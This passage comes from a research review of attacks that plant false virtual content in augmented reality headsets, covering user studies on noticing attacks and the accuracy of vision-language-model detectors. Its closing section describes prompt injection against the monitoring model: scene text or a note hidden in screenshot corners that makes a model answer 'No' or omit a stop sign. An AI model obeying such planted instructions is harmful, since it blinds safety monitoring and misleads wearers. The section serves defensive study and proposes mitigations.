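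A warning therefore did little to help people recognise the invisible box. Those who suspected an attack usually named the wrong one, such as an overloaded server. One participant who found that a finished part of the puzzle had moved told their partner, "Just stop doing everything for now!" Another said attacks are easier to identify when working alone, because with a partner "there are two suspects".

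### Comfort is not a test of noticing

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that most of their attacks go "largely unnoticed". They built 14 attacks into a shooting game, a comic book, a shop and a travel application. In one, an invisible advertisement receives a click that the user meant for something else. In another, the application generates false clicks on an advertisement behind the user. Each of four groups of 20 people was exposed to one category of attack, and a fifth group was exposed to none.

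The researchers inferred from participants' ratings and comments that people hadn't noticed the attacks. They didn't ask about this directly, and they avoided questions about advertisements so as not to influence the answers. In three of the four attack groups, the number of complaints did not differ significantly from that in the group without attacks. In the fourth group, the attacks blocked parts of the application. Participants in that group rated the difficulty of the task 3.55 out of 5, compared with 1.25 without an attack, and complained about delays and pop-ups.

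As with the altered photographs in *SCOOTER*, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two groups had the same experience. One of the three supposedly unnoticed categories was attacks that extract private information. People in that group rated the application 3.80 out of 5 for friendliness, compared with 4.75 without an attack. Given the reported spread of scores, a gap this large is unlikely to be chance (t ≈ 4). Some users' cursors froze or responded late, so those users may well have noticed something was wrong.

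The conclusion is more believable for the attacks behind the user's back, but also less interesting, because people can't notice an object they never see. These applications also surrounded people with virtual scenes, so the study doesn't show how well they would pick out a false object among real ones.

### Distraction and deception

Cheng and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of false content from the effect of any sudden content. Participants wore a Quest 2 with an added camera that showed them the room. They had to click a mouse when a red box on a real monitor turned green. In some trials the headset drew a second box, deliberately misaligned and partly transparent so that participants could still see the real one.

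Of the 21 participants, 15 clicked too early when the real box was red and the virtual one green, and 6 did when both were red. Nobody clicked early in the 168 trials without virtual content. The false colour therefore misled about nine more people than the mere appearance of a virtual box, but every participant saw the attacks in the same order and may have been more careful by the later one.

Slow reactions depended much less on deception. Sixteen people reacted unusually slowly when the real box turned green and the virtual one was red, and 14 did when both were green. Most of the delay seems to have come from surprise, so a benign application could cause it too. Even in trials from the same round that had no virtual box, 39 percent of clicks were unusually slow, compared with 6 percent in the round without virtual content.

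The same holds for sound. Otsuka and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use sounds to make players turn their heads, pointing the headset's cameras at private areas of a room. They used everyday sounds, including a vibrating phone and a human voice, and one sound that belonged to the game. Fifteen of the 30 players reported turning at least once. Players turned nearly as often for sounds they thought came from the game (17 of 88, or 19 percent) as for sounds they thought came from the real room (5 of 22, or 23 percent), although the researchers had expected people to turn because they mistook the sound for a real one.

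These figures rely on what players remembered, because the researchers have not yet analysed the headset's record of head movements. A quick glance is easy to forget, so the true number of turns could be higher. Seventeen players also said the sounds reduced their concentration, and seven reported making mistakes in the game.

In Cheng and colleagues' memory test, 7 of the 20 interviewees thought at first that the phone sounds were real. With the sound playing, 12 participants failed at the fourth level, compared with 2 in the quiet round. Some of the others knew the sound came from the headset but still lost their place because its rhythm clashed with the flashing buttons they were trying to remember.

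### Delays in a mixed reality rescue

Zhu and colleagues also studied wearers using the training platform *CAESAR*, but they report no results for false objects. They recruited 22 people aged 19 to 32, who worked in pairs to find and rescue virtual hostages. Each pair completed two missions of about 25 minutes in a virtual five-storey building while the software lowered the frame rate and delayed the picture's response to their actions. The researchers report that these disruptions measurably affected performance and behaviour.

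Pop-up questions during the missions covered engagement and trust. Zhu and colleagues set out to measure performance, adaptation and user experience, not whether users noticed the delays or suspected an attacker. They also built two attacks with false content into the platform but didn't test them on the participants. One displays wrong information about a dangerous object, and the other shows the object in one place while it causes damage in another.

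### What helps people notice

Touch was the most reliable test in *Is It Real?*, and 16 of the 26 participants described using it. One said they either spotted a false object immediately or discovered it only by touching it. Sight was less reliable, partly because the headset's camera picture made real objects look slightly artificial too. But touch can come too late, because reaching out to check a copied block also started the advertisement, and the wearer has to walk towards a distant obstacle to touch it.

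People can also get around an attack without realising they have done so. In the collaboration study, many participants escaped the invisible box by walking up to an object and grabbing it by hand, but only one mentioned this afterwards. Participants took an average of 6.5 minutes with the box and 5.3 minutes without it, yet rated their own performance slightly higher with it, though neither difference was statistically significant.

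Attention matters even when the thing to notice is large and real. Cheng and colleagues asked participants to count virtual playing cards while a message on the monitor told them to raise their hand. The message grew and finally flashed in different colours. Thirteen of the 21 participants reacted only after the cards had gone. The researchers had told 16 participants to stay aware of their surroundings. Six of them reacted while the cards were still showing, as did 2 of the other 5. The instruction made no visible difference, but five people are too few for a fair comparison.

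Time pressure seems to have a similar effect. In a trial run of the collaboration study, participants were so concerned about finishing on time that they paid little attention to the attacks. Sajid and colleagues removed the time limit for the main study, so participants may have recognized the attacks more often than people with a deadline would.

In *Modeling Object Attention in Mobile AR for Intrinsic Cognitive Security*, Dirksen, Kumaran and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions that predict what people take in. They combined 1,152 tests of whether participants in four augmented reality treasure hunts remembered coming across particular objects. In one hunt, only 17 percent remembered a real billboard, while everyone remembered several of the virtual objects. Being virtual did not by itself make an object easy or hard to remember.

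Their statistical model explains about a quarter of the variation in recall. Its strongest predictor is whether people knew a memory test was coming, and those who knew remembered less. Dirksen and colleagues attribute this to differences between the hunts rather than to the warning. The only hunt that gave such a warning also asked about the most objects. Among scene features, the time an object was in view had by far the most weight and lighting had very little, although the abstract lists lighting as a primary driver. None of the hunts included an attack, and people can see an object and later forget it, so the results are only an indirect guide to what a wearer would notice.

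Users' expectations can help or harm them. Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants learned to ignore the virtual boxes and reacted faster to later ones. Another participant decided to rely on the virtual green box after noticing that it agreed with the real one, then clicked wrongly when a virtual red box appeared. An attacker could exploit this trust by showing accurate virtual content for a while before showing false content. In the collaboration study, people who expected attacks also saw them where there were none.

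How well an object fits the scene seems to affect suspicion more than attention. Corridors often contain boxes and wet-floor signs, and participants rated these obstacles among the most plausible attacks even when they knew the objects were virtual. Players who heard the sounds often ruled out a real source when it didn't suit their surroundings. In the treasure hunts, by contrast, how well an object suited its setting had almost no effect on whether people remembered it.

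### A way to check

Wang et al. and Cheng et al. both propose a control that hides all virtual content so that the wearer can see what is really there. The headset would have to provide it, because a malicious application could ignore the command. The control would reveal a copied block without the wearer having to touch it, show the real bin under the virtual flowers, and let people who walk around a virtual box see whether anything is behind it.

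Constant warnings would be harder to tolerate. Eighteen of the 26 participants in *Is It Real?* wanted clear markings in risky situations, such as walking, and fewer markings elsewhere. A button avoids that compromise, but it only helps wearers who think to press it.

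## Software that watches for manipulated scenes

Monitoring software could check scenes even when the wearer suspects nothing. Several recent detectors look for changes in a scene's meaning, because an attacker can change the number on a sign by altering very few pixels.

### Comparing the camera view with the augmented view

Xiu and Gorlatova (2025), in *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, describe a detector called VIM-Sense that uses both the raw camera image and the image with virtual content added. Suppose an application draws a mirrored "3" over a road sign so that "Exit 3" reads as "Exit 8". The check then has four steps:

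1. The system captures the two images at the same moment and lines them up.
2. Text-recognition software reads both, finding "Exit 3" in one and "Exit 8" in the other.
3. A vision-language model receives the images and the text, and describes first the real scene and then the virtual content.
4. The model compares the meanings, works out whether the change could mislead someone, and ends its answer with "Yes" or "No".

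The researchers tested VIM-Sense on AR-VIM, their dataset of 452 pairs of short videos covering 202 scenes. In 241 pairs the virtual content changes the scene's meaning, and in 211 it is harmless. For example, an attack changes a food label from "traces of nuts" to "traces of milk", while the harmless version changes it to "nut ingredients".

With GPT-4o, VIM-Sense classified 88.94 percent of the pairs correctly and took about 7 seconds. Removing the text-recognition step lowered accuracy to 86.95 percent, a difference of only nine videos. Changing the model lowered it much more, to 75 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 55 percent with a small open model, barely above the 53 percent from always answering "Yes".

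An earlier system from the same university, which Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova (2025), in *ViDDAR*, describe, has separate checks for two kinds of attack. The first looks for virtual content that hides something important, such as an arrow drawn over a stop sign. A vision-language model names the most important object in the raw image, and other software traces its outline. If K is the set of pixels that the object fills and V the set that the virtual content fills, the system reports an obstruction when

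|K ∩ V| ≥ 0.25 × |K|,

that is, when virtual content covers at least a quarter of the object. It then makes the virtual content translucent.

This check was right for up to 92.15 percent of 306 image pairs. GPT-4o was right for only 81 percent when asked directly whether the object was covered, so measuring the overlap helped. But the researchers chose the one-quarter threshold after examining the same images, so accuracy on new scenes might be lower. The reported delay of 533 milliseconds excludes the time the model takes to name the important object. Queries to the cloud model typically take more than six seconds, so the system can't respond within 533 milliseconds to a sign that has just come into view.

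ViDDAR's second check looks for virtual content that misrepresents a real object. A virtual plant on top of a smart speaker, for example, could make someone water the speaker. The content counts as an attack only if it lines up with the object, matches the style of the scene and gives a false impression. GPT-4o classified 82.46 percent of 114 image pairs correctly, in an average of 9.62 seconds.

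### Tampering that both images contain

ViDDAR finds virtual content by finding pixels that differ between the raw and augmented images. If someone tapes a false exit sign to the wall, both images contain it, so ViDDAR finds no difference. The same is true if an attacker alters the camera frame before the headset copies it. In its video tests, VIM-Sense started a check only when the two images differed, so neither attack would have reached the vision-language model.

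The comparison is therefore a defence against applications that draw false content, not against attackers who change the room or the camera feed.

Comparing meanings also misses timing attacks, such as the display delays that Zhu and colleagues tested, because the right objects still appear. Interference with motion sensors requires other checks, such as the vibrator that Jiang and colleagues attached to a headset.

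### What the prompt assumes about the wearer

The standard VIM-Sense prompt includes instructions to disregard virtual content that is obvious or that keeps roughly the original meaning. It also includes the sentence "The user is not so easy to be fooled or get confused." Xiu and Gorlatova tried removing that sentence, then replacing all of this guidance with a statement that the user is easily fooled.

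| Assumption in the prompt | Attacks detected, out of 241 | Harmless videos flagged, out of 211 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is not easily fooled | 215 (89%) | 24 (11%) | 88.94% |
| That sentence removed | 212 (88%) | 41 (19%) | 84.51% |
| User is easily fooled | 228 (95%) | 125 (59%) | 69.47% |

The last prompt caught 13 more attacks than the standard one but raised 101 more false alarms. The assumption about gullibility may not explain the whole difference, because this prompt also left out the instruction to ignore changes that keep the original meaning.

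The right assumption depends on how easily real wearers are fooled, which these tests didn't measure. Telling the model to ignore obvious content is risky in any case, because most people in the experiment by Wang and colleagues walked around obstacles they knew were virtual.

### Comparing a scene with its own past

A detector may not have access to a raw image. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Graph for Cognitive Attack Reasoning in Augmented Reality*, instead compare each new frame with earlier frames of the same scene. A perception graph records the objects in a scene and the relations between them. A vision-language model describes each object, and software converts the description into a list of numbers so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between an old and a new description is

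distance = √(1 − similarity).

In the demonstration, which used a scene with an agricultural drone, the distance averaged 0.32 even when nothing was wrong, because the model words its descriptions differently each time. The standard deviation was 0.11. A changed route scored 0.72, a fake control panel 0.64 and a deleted map 1.00. The suggested alarm level is two standard deviations above the average, or 0.54. If the normal distances follow a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of harmless comparisons would exceed that level, which at one comparison a second would average more than one false alarm a minute.

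Chen, Andreyev and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Interpretable Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality*, developed this idea into a detector called CADAR. It adds a particle filter, a statistical method that here blends each new observation with similar earlier ones so that a single erratic description does less damage. To find altered text or altered objects, CADAR calculates

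M = (z − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − c),

where z is the new description or appearance in numerical form, c is the average of earlier unflagged ones and Σ describes how much they normally vary. A large M means that the object has changed more than usual. CADAR also reports a removal when an important object is missing for two frames, and an addition when a new object seems out of place.

Chen and colleagues tested CADAR on 160 attack videos in an extended version of AR-VIM. It scored 80.1 percent, compared with 69.4 percent for Gemini 2.5, the best of four alternatives. But they scored CADAR on individual frames and the alternatives on whole videos, so the comparison isn't fair. In the abstract of a revised version from November 2025, they call the experiments "preliminary" and omit the 80.1 percent score, but still report "consistent advantages".

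All 160 videos contained an attack, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. CADAR sets its threshold for M so that a harmless object should exceed it 1 percent of the time. If a frame contains ten objects and each gets two independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

CADAR also needs reference frames of the scene from before the attack begins. It detected about 80 percent of text changes with 11 reference frames, but only about 55 percent with 3. If a false sign is present from the start, it becomes part of the reference. A very gradual change might also escape detection, because CADAR adds each frame that raises no alarm to its record of what is normal.

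### Looking for contradictions on the display

ContrAR, a benchmark of contradictory virtual content that Xiu and colleagues published in April 2026, gives the detector only the finished picture. It contains 312 videos recorded on a Quest 3 in five kinds of application, including navigation, safety inspection and shopping. In half of the videos, two pieces of virtual content contradict each other. For example, a message tells the user to park beside a virtual "No Parking" sign.

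GPT-5 was the most accurate of 11 models, classifying 88.14 percent of the videos correctly from a single frame, but it took 19.3 seconds. GPT-4o reached 84.62 percent in 7.3 seconds when given three frames. The fastest model, the small Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, took 4.1 seconds but scored 58 percent, when guessing would score 50. Extra frames helped seven of the models and made the other four worse. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5, so a monitor could probably do better now.

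The prompt may cause some of the errors. The correct answer depends on whether the virtual content contradicts itself, but the final question in the prompt is whether the content could cause misunderstanding, distraction or harm. A model could reasonably answer "Yes" about a distracting but consistent scene and be marked wrong.

A more basic limitation is that an attacker can avoid contradictions. A single virtual exit sign that points the wrong way doesn't contradict any other virtual content. A false arrow with a matching false label doesn't either, and it would also look more convincing to the wearer. ContrAR therefore tests whether models can spot inconsistent attacks, which are also the ones a wearer has the best chance of noticing.

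### Most alarms would be false

High accuracy on these datasets can hide a practical problem, because about half of the test scenes contain attacks and real attacks are probably much rarer. If a share p of scenes contains an attack, and a monitor flags a share r of attacked scenes and a share q of harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is

pr / [pr + (1 − p)q].

Suppose one scene in 10,000 is attacked, and the monitor catches 90 percent of attacks and flags 10 percent of harmless scenes. In 10,000 scenes it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. The attack rate here is invented because nobody has measured it, but published results can replace the other two numbers. For example, ViDDAR's precision and recall imply that its second check flagged 13 of 70 harmless image pairs.

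| Detector | Attacks detected | Harmless scenes flagged | Real alarms, if 1 scene in 10,000 is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 90% | 10% | 1 in 1,100 |
| VIM-Sense, standard prompt | 89% | 11% | 1 in 1,300 |
| ViDDAR, misleading content | 84% | 19% | 1 in 2,200 |
| VIM-Sense, user easily fooled | 95% | 59% | 1 in 6,300 |

In the AR-VIM tests, by contrast, 90 percent of the alarms from the standard prompt were real. The false-alarm rate might be lower in everyday use, because the researchers designed most of the harmless videos to resemble attacks. But it would have to fall to about one in 11,000 harmless scenes for half of the alarms in the illustration to be real. A set of 211 harmless videos is much too small to establish such a rate. Even if none of them triggered an alarm, the result would be consistent with a true rate of up to 1.4 percent.

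Wearers who get hundreds of false warnings will probably start to ignore them, which would help a real attack go unnoticed. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the software responds. Making an arrow translucent for a moment is much less disruptive than interrupting the wearer with a warning.

Developers could reduce false alarms by running the check only on request. In VIM-Sense's phone test, the check ran when the user pressed a button, and ViDDAR's second check also ran on request. People are more likely to request a check when something looks wrong, so more of the alarms would be real. But they wouldn't request one for an attack they hadn't noticed, and catching those attacks is the main advantage of a monitor.

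### Nine metres before the warning

At a normal walking speed of 1.35 m/s, a person covers

1.35 × 7 = 9.45 metres

while VIM-Sense completes a check. The distance is 13 metres for ViDDAR's second check and 26 metres for GPT-5 on ContrAR. Someone who follows a false arrow at a junction could be well down the wrong corridor before a warning appears. Someone comparing prices in a shop may still be looking at the false label.

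Xiu and colleagues argue that misleading content tends to stay in place, so occasional checks are enough. This is reasonable for a label on a speaker, but not for a direction the wearer follows immediately. A headset could hold back new virtual content until it passes the check, but then all new content would appear several seconds late.

Xiu (2025), in *Toward Safe, Trustworthy and Realistic Augmented Reality User Experience*, plans to combine small models on a nearby server with larger ones in the cloud. The small models could handle quick checks, but small models were among the least accurate on ContrAR. Delay and accuracy both depend on models that change quickly, so the distances above describe the published tests, not a fixed limit.

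### Whether the test attacks were stealthy

The datasets differ in how noticeable their attacks are to a person. For ViDDAR's obstruction test, the researchers placed geometric shapes at random, which a wearer would easily see even without knowing what was behind them. AR-VIM comes closer to a stealthy attack because its designers added as little as possible and matched the colours, lighting and position of the real scene.

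In 307 of the 452 AR-VIM pairs, the background is a flat picture on a monitor, filmed with a phone, so the videos lack the depth cues of a real room. A headset wearer, who sees with two eyes and can move their head, might notice that a false "8" floats slightly in front of the sign, but a flat video can't show that gap.

Human reviewers mainly checked the labels. Twenty people reviewed samples from ViDDAR's datasets, 26 reviewed AR-VIM and 10 reviewed ContrAR. Average agreement was above 4 out of 5 in every category for ViDDAR, 4.53 for AR-VIM and 4.66 for ContrAR. The AR-VIM reviewers had just read about this type of attack and saw the original beside the altered version. Their agreement shows that people can recognise the attacks under those conditions, not that the attacks go unnoticed. Xiu and Gorlatova acknowledge this and plan tests in which people see only the augmented view.

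In a small pilot in Xiu and Gorlatova (2025), *Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, three people wearing a Quest 3 drove a toy car through a miniature city in which virtual text had changed the "hospital" sign to "hotel". Two of them didn't realise that the text was false and drove to the hospital when asked to go to the hotel. With so few testers, the true share of people who would be fooled could be anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent. A toy building also offers fewer clues to its purpose than a real hospital.

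The results also come from a small group of researchers. Xiu and Gorlatova worked on ViDDAR, VIM-Sense, ContrAR and CADAR, and each team ran its tests on a dataset it had built or extended itself. Attacks designed by an outside team to evade these detectors would be a harder test.

### Attacking the monitor itself

None of these evaluations included an attack on the monitoring model, and ContrAR explicitly assumes in its threat model that the monitoring model is trustworthy. VIM-Sense copies any text it finds in the augmented scene into the model's prompt, so an attacker could place text in the scene that instructs the model to answer "No", much as printed text misled the assistants in smart glasses. The wearer could normally see this text, so it is a poor choice for a stealthy attack.

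*Through Human Eyes and Machine Eyes* (Xiu, 2026) shows how an attacker might hide instructions to an AI model from the person wearing the headset. A Quest 3 screenshot is rectangular, but the wearer's view through the lenses is roughly oval, so the corners of the screenshot can contain things the wearer can't see. Xiu placed a virtual note in the upper right corner of a road scene. The note told the model not to mention the stop sign. When asked which object was most related to safety, GPT-5.4 answered "The road intersection." It had named the stop sign when shown the scene without the note.

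This was a single demonstration with the author as the only observer, and GPT-5.4 was answering a question about the scene, not looking for attacks. It doesn't give a success rate against a monitor. But a monitor that uses screenshots would also receive the corners that the wearer can't see, and a virtual note can stay in the corner as the wearer's head turns.

A screenshot can also omit content that the observer sees. In another of Xiu's examples, the screenshot left out contact details near the bottom of the observer's view, so a monitor could miss false content placed there.

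Xiu suggests ignoring or blurring the parts of a screenshot that the wearer can't see. This would remove the hidden note but wouldn't restore the missing strip at the bottom. Masking all suspicious text, as *Devil in the Lens* did for assistants, could protect the model from instructions in it, but might also erase the altered words that VIM-Sense needs to compare.

Wang and colleagues list some defences that don't depend on a model's interpretation of the scene: platform rules on what applications may display, access controls for individual virtual objects, and records of where content came from. The headset's own software is better placed to apply these than a monitor like ContrAR's, which runs as an ordinary application.
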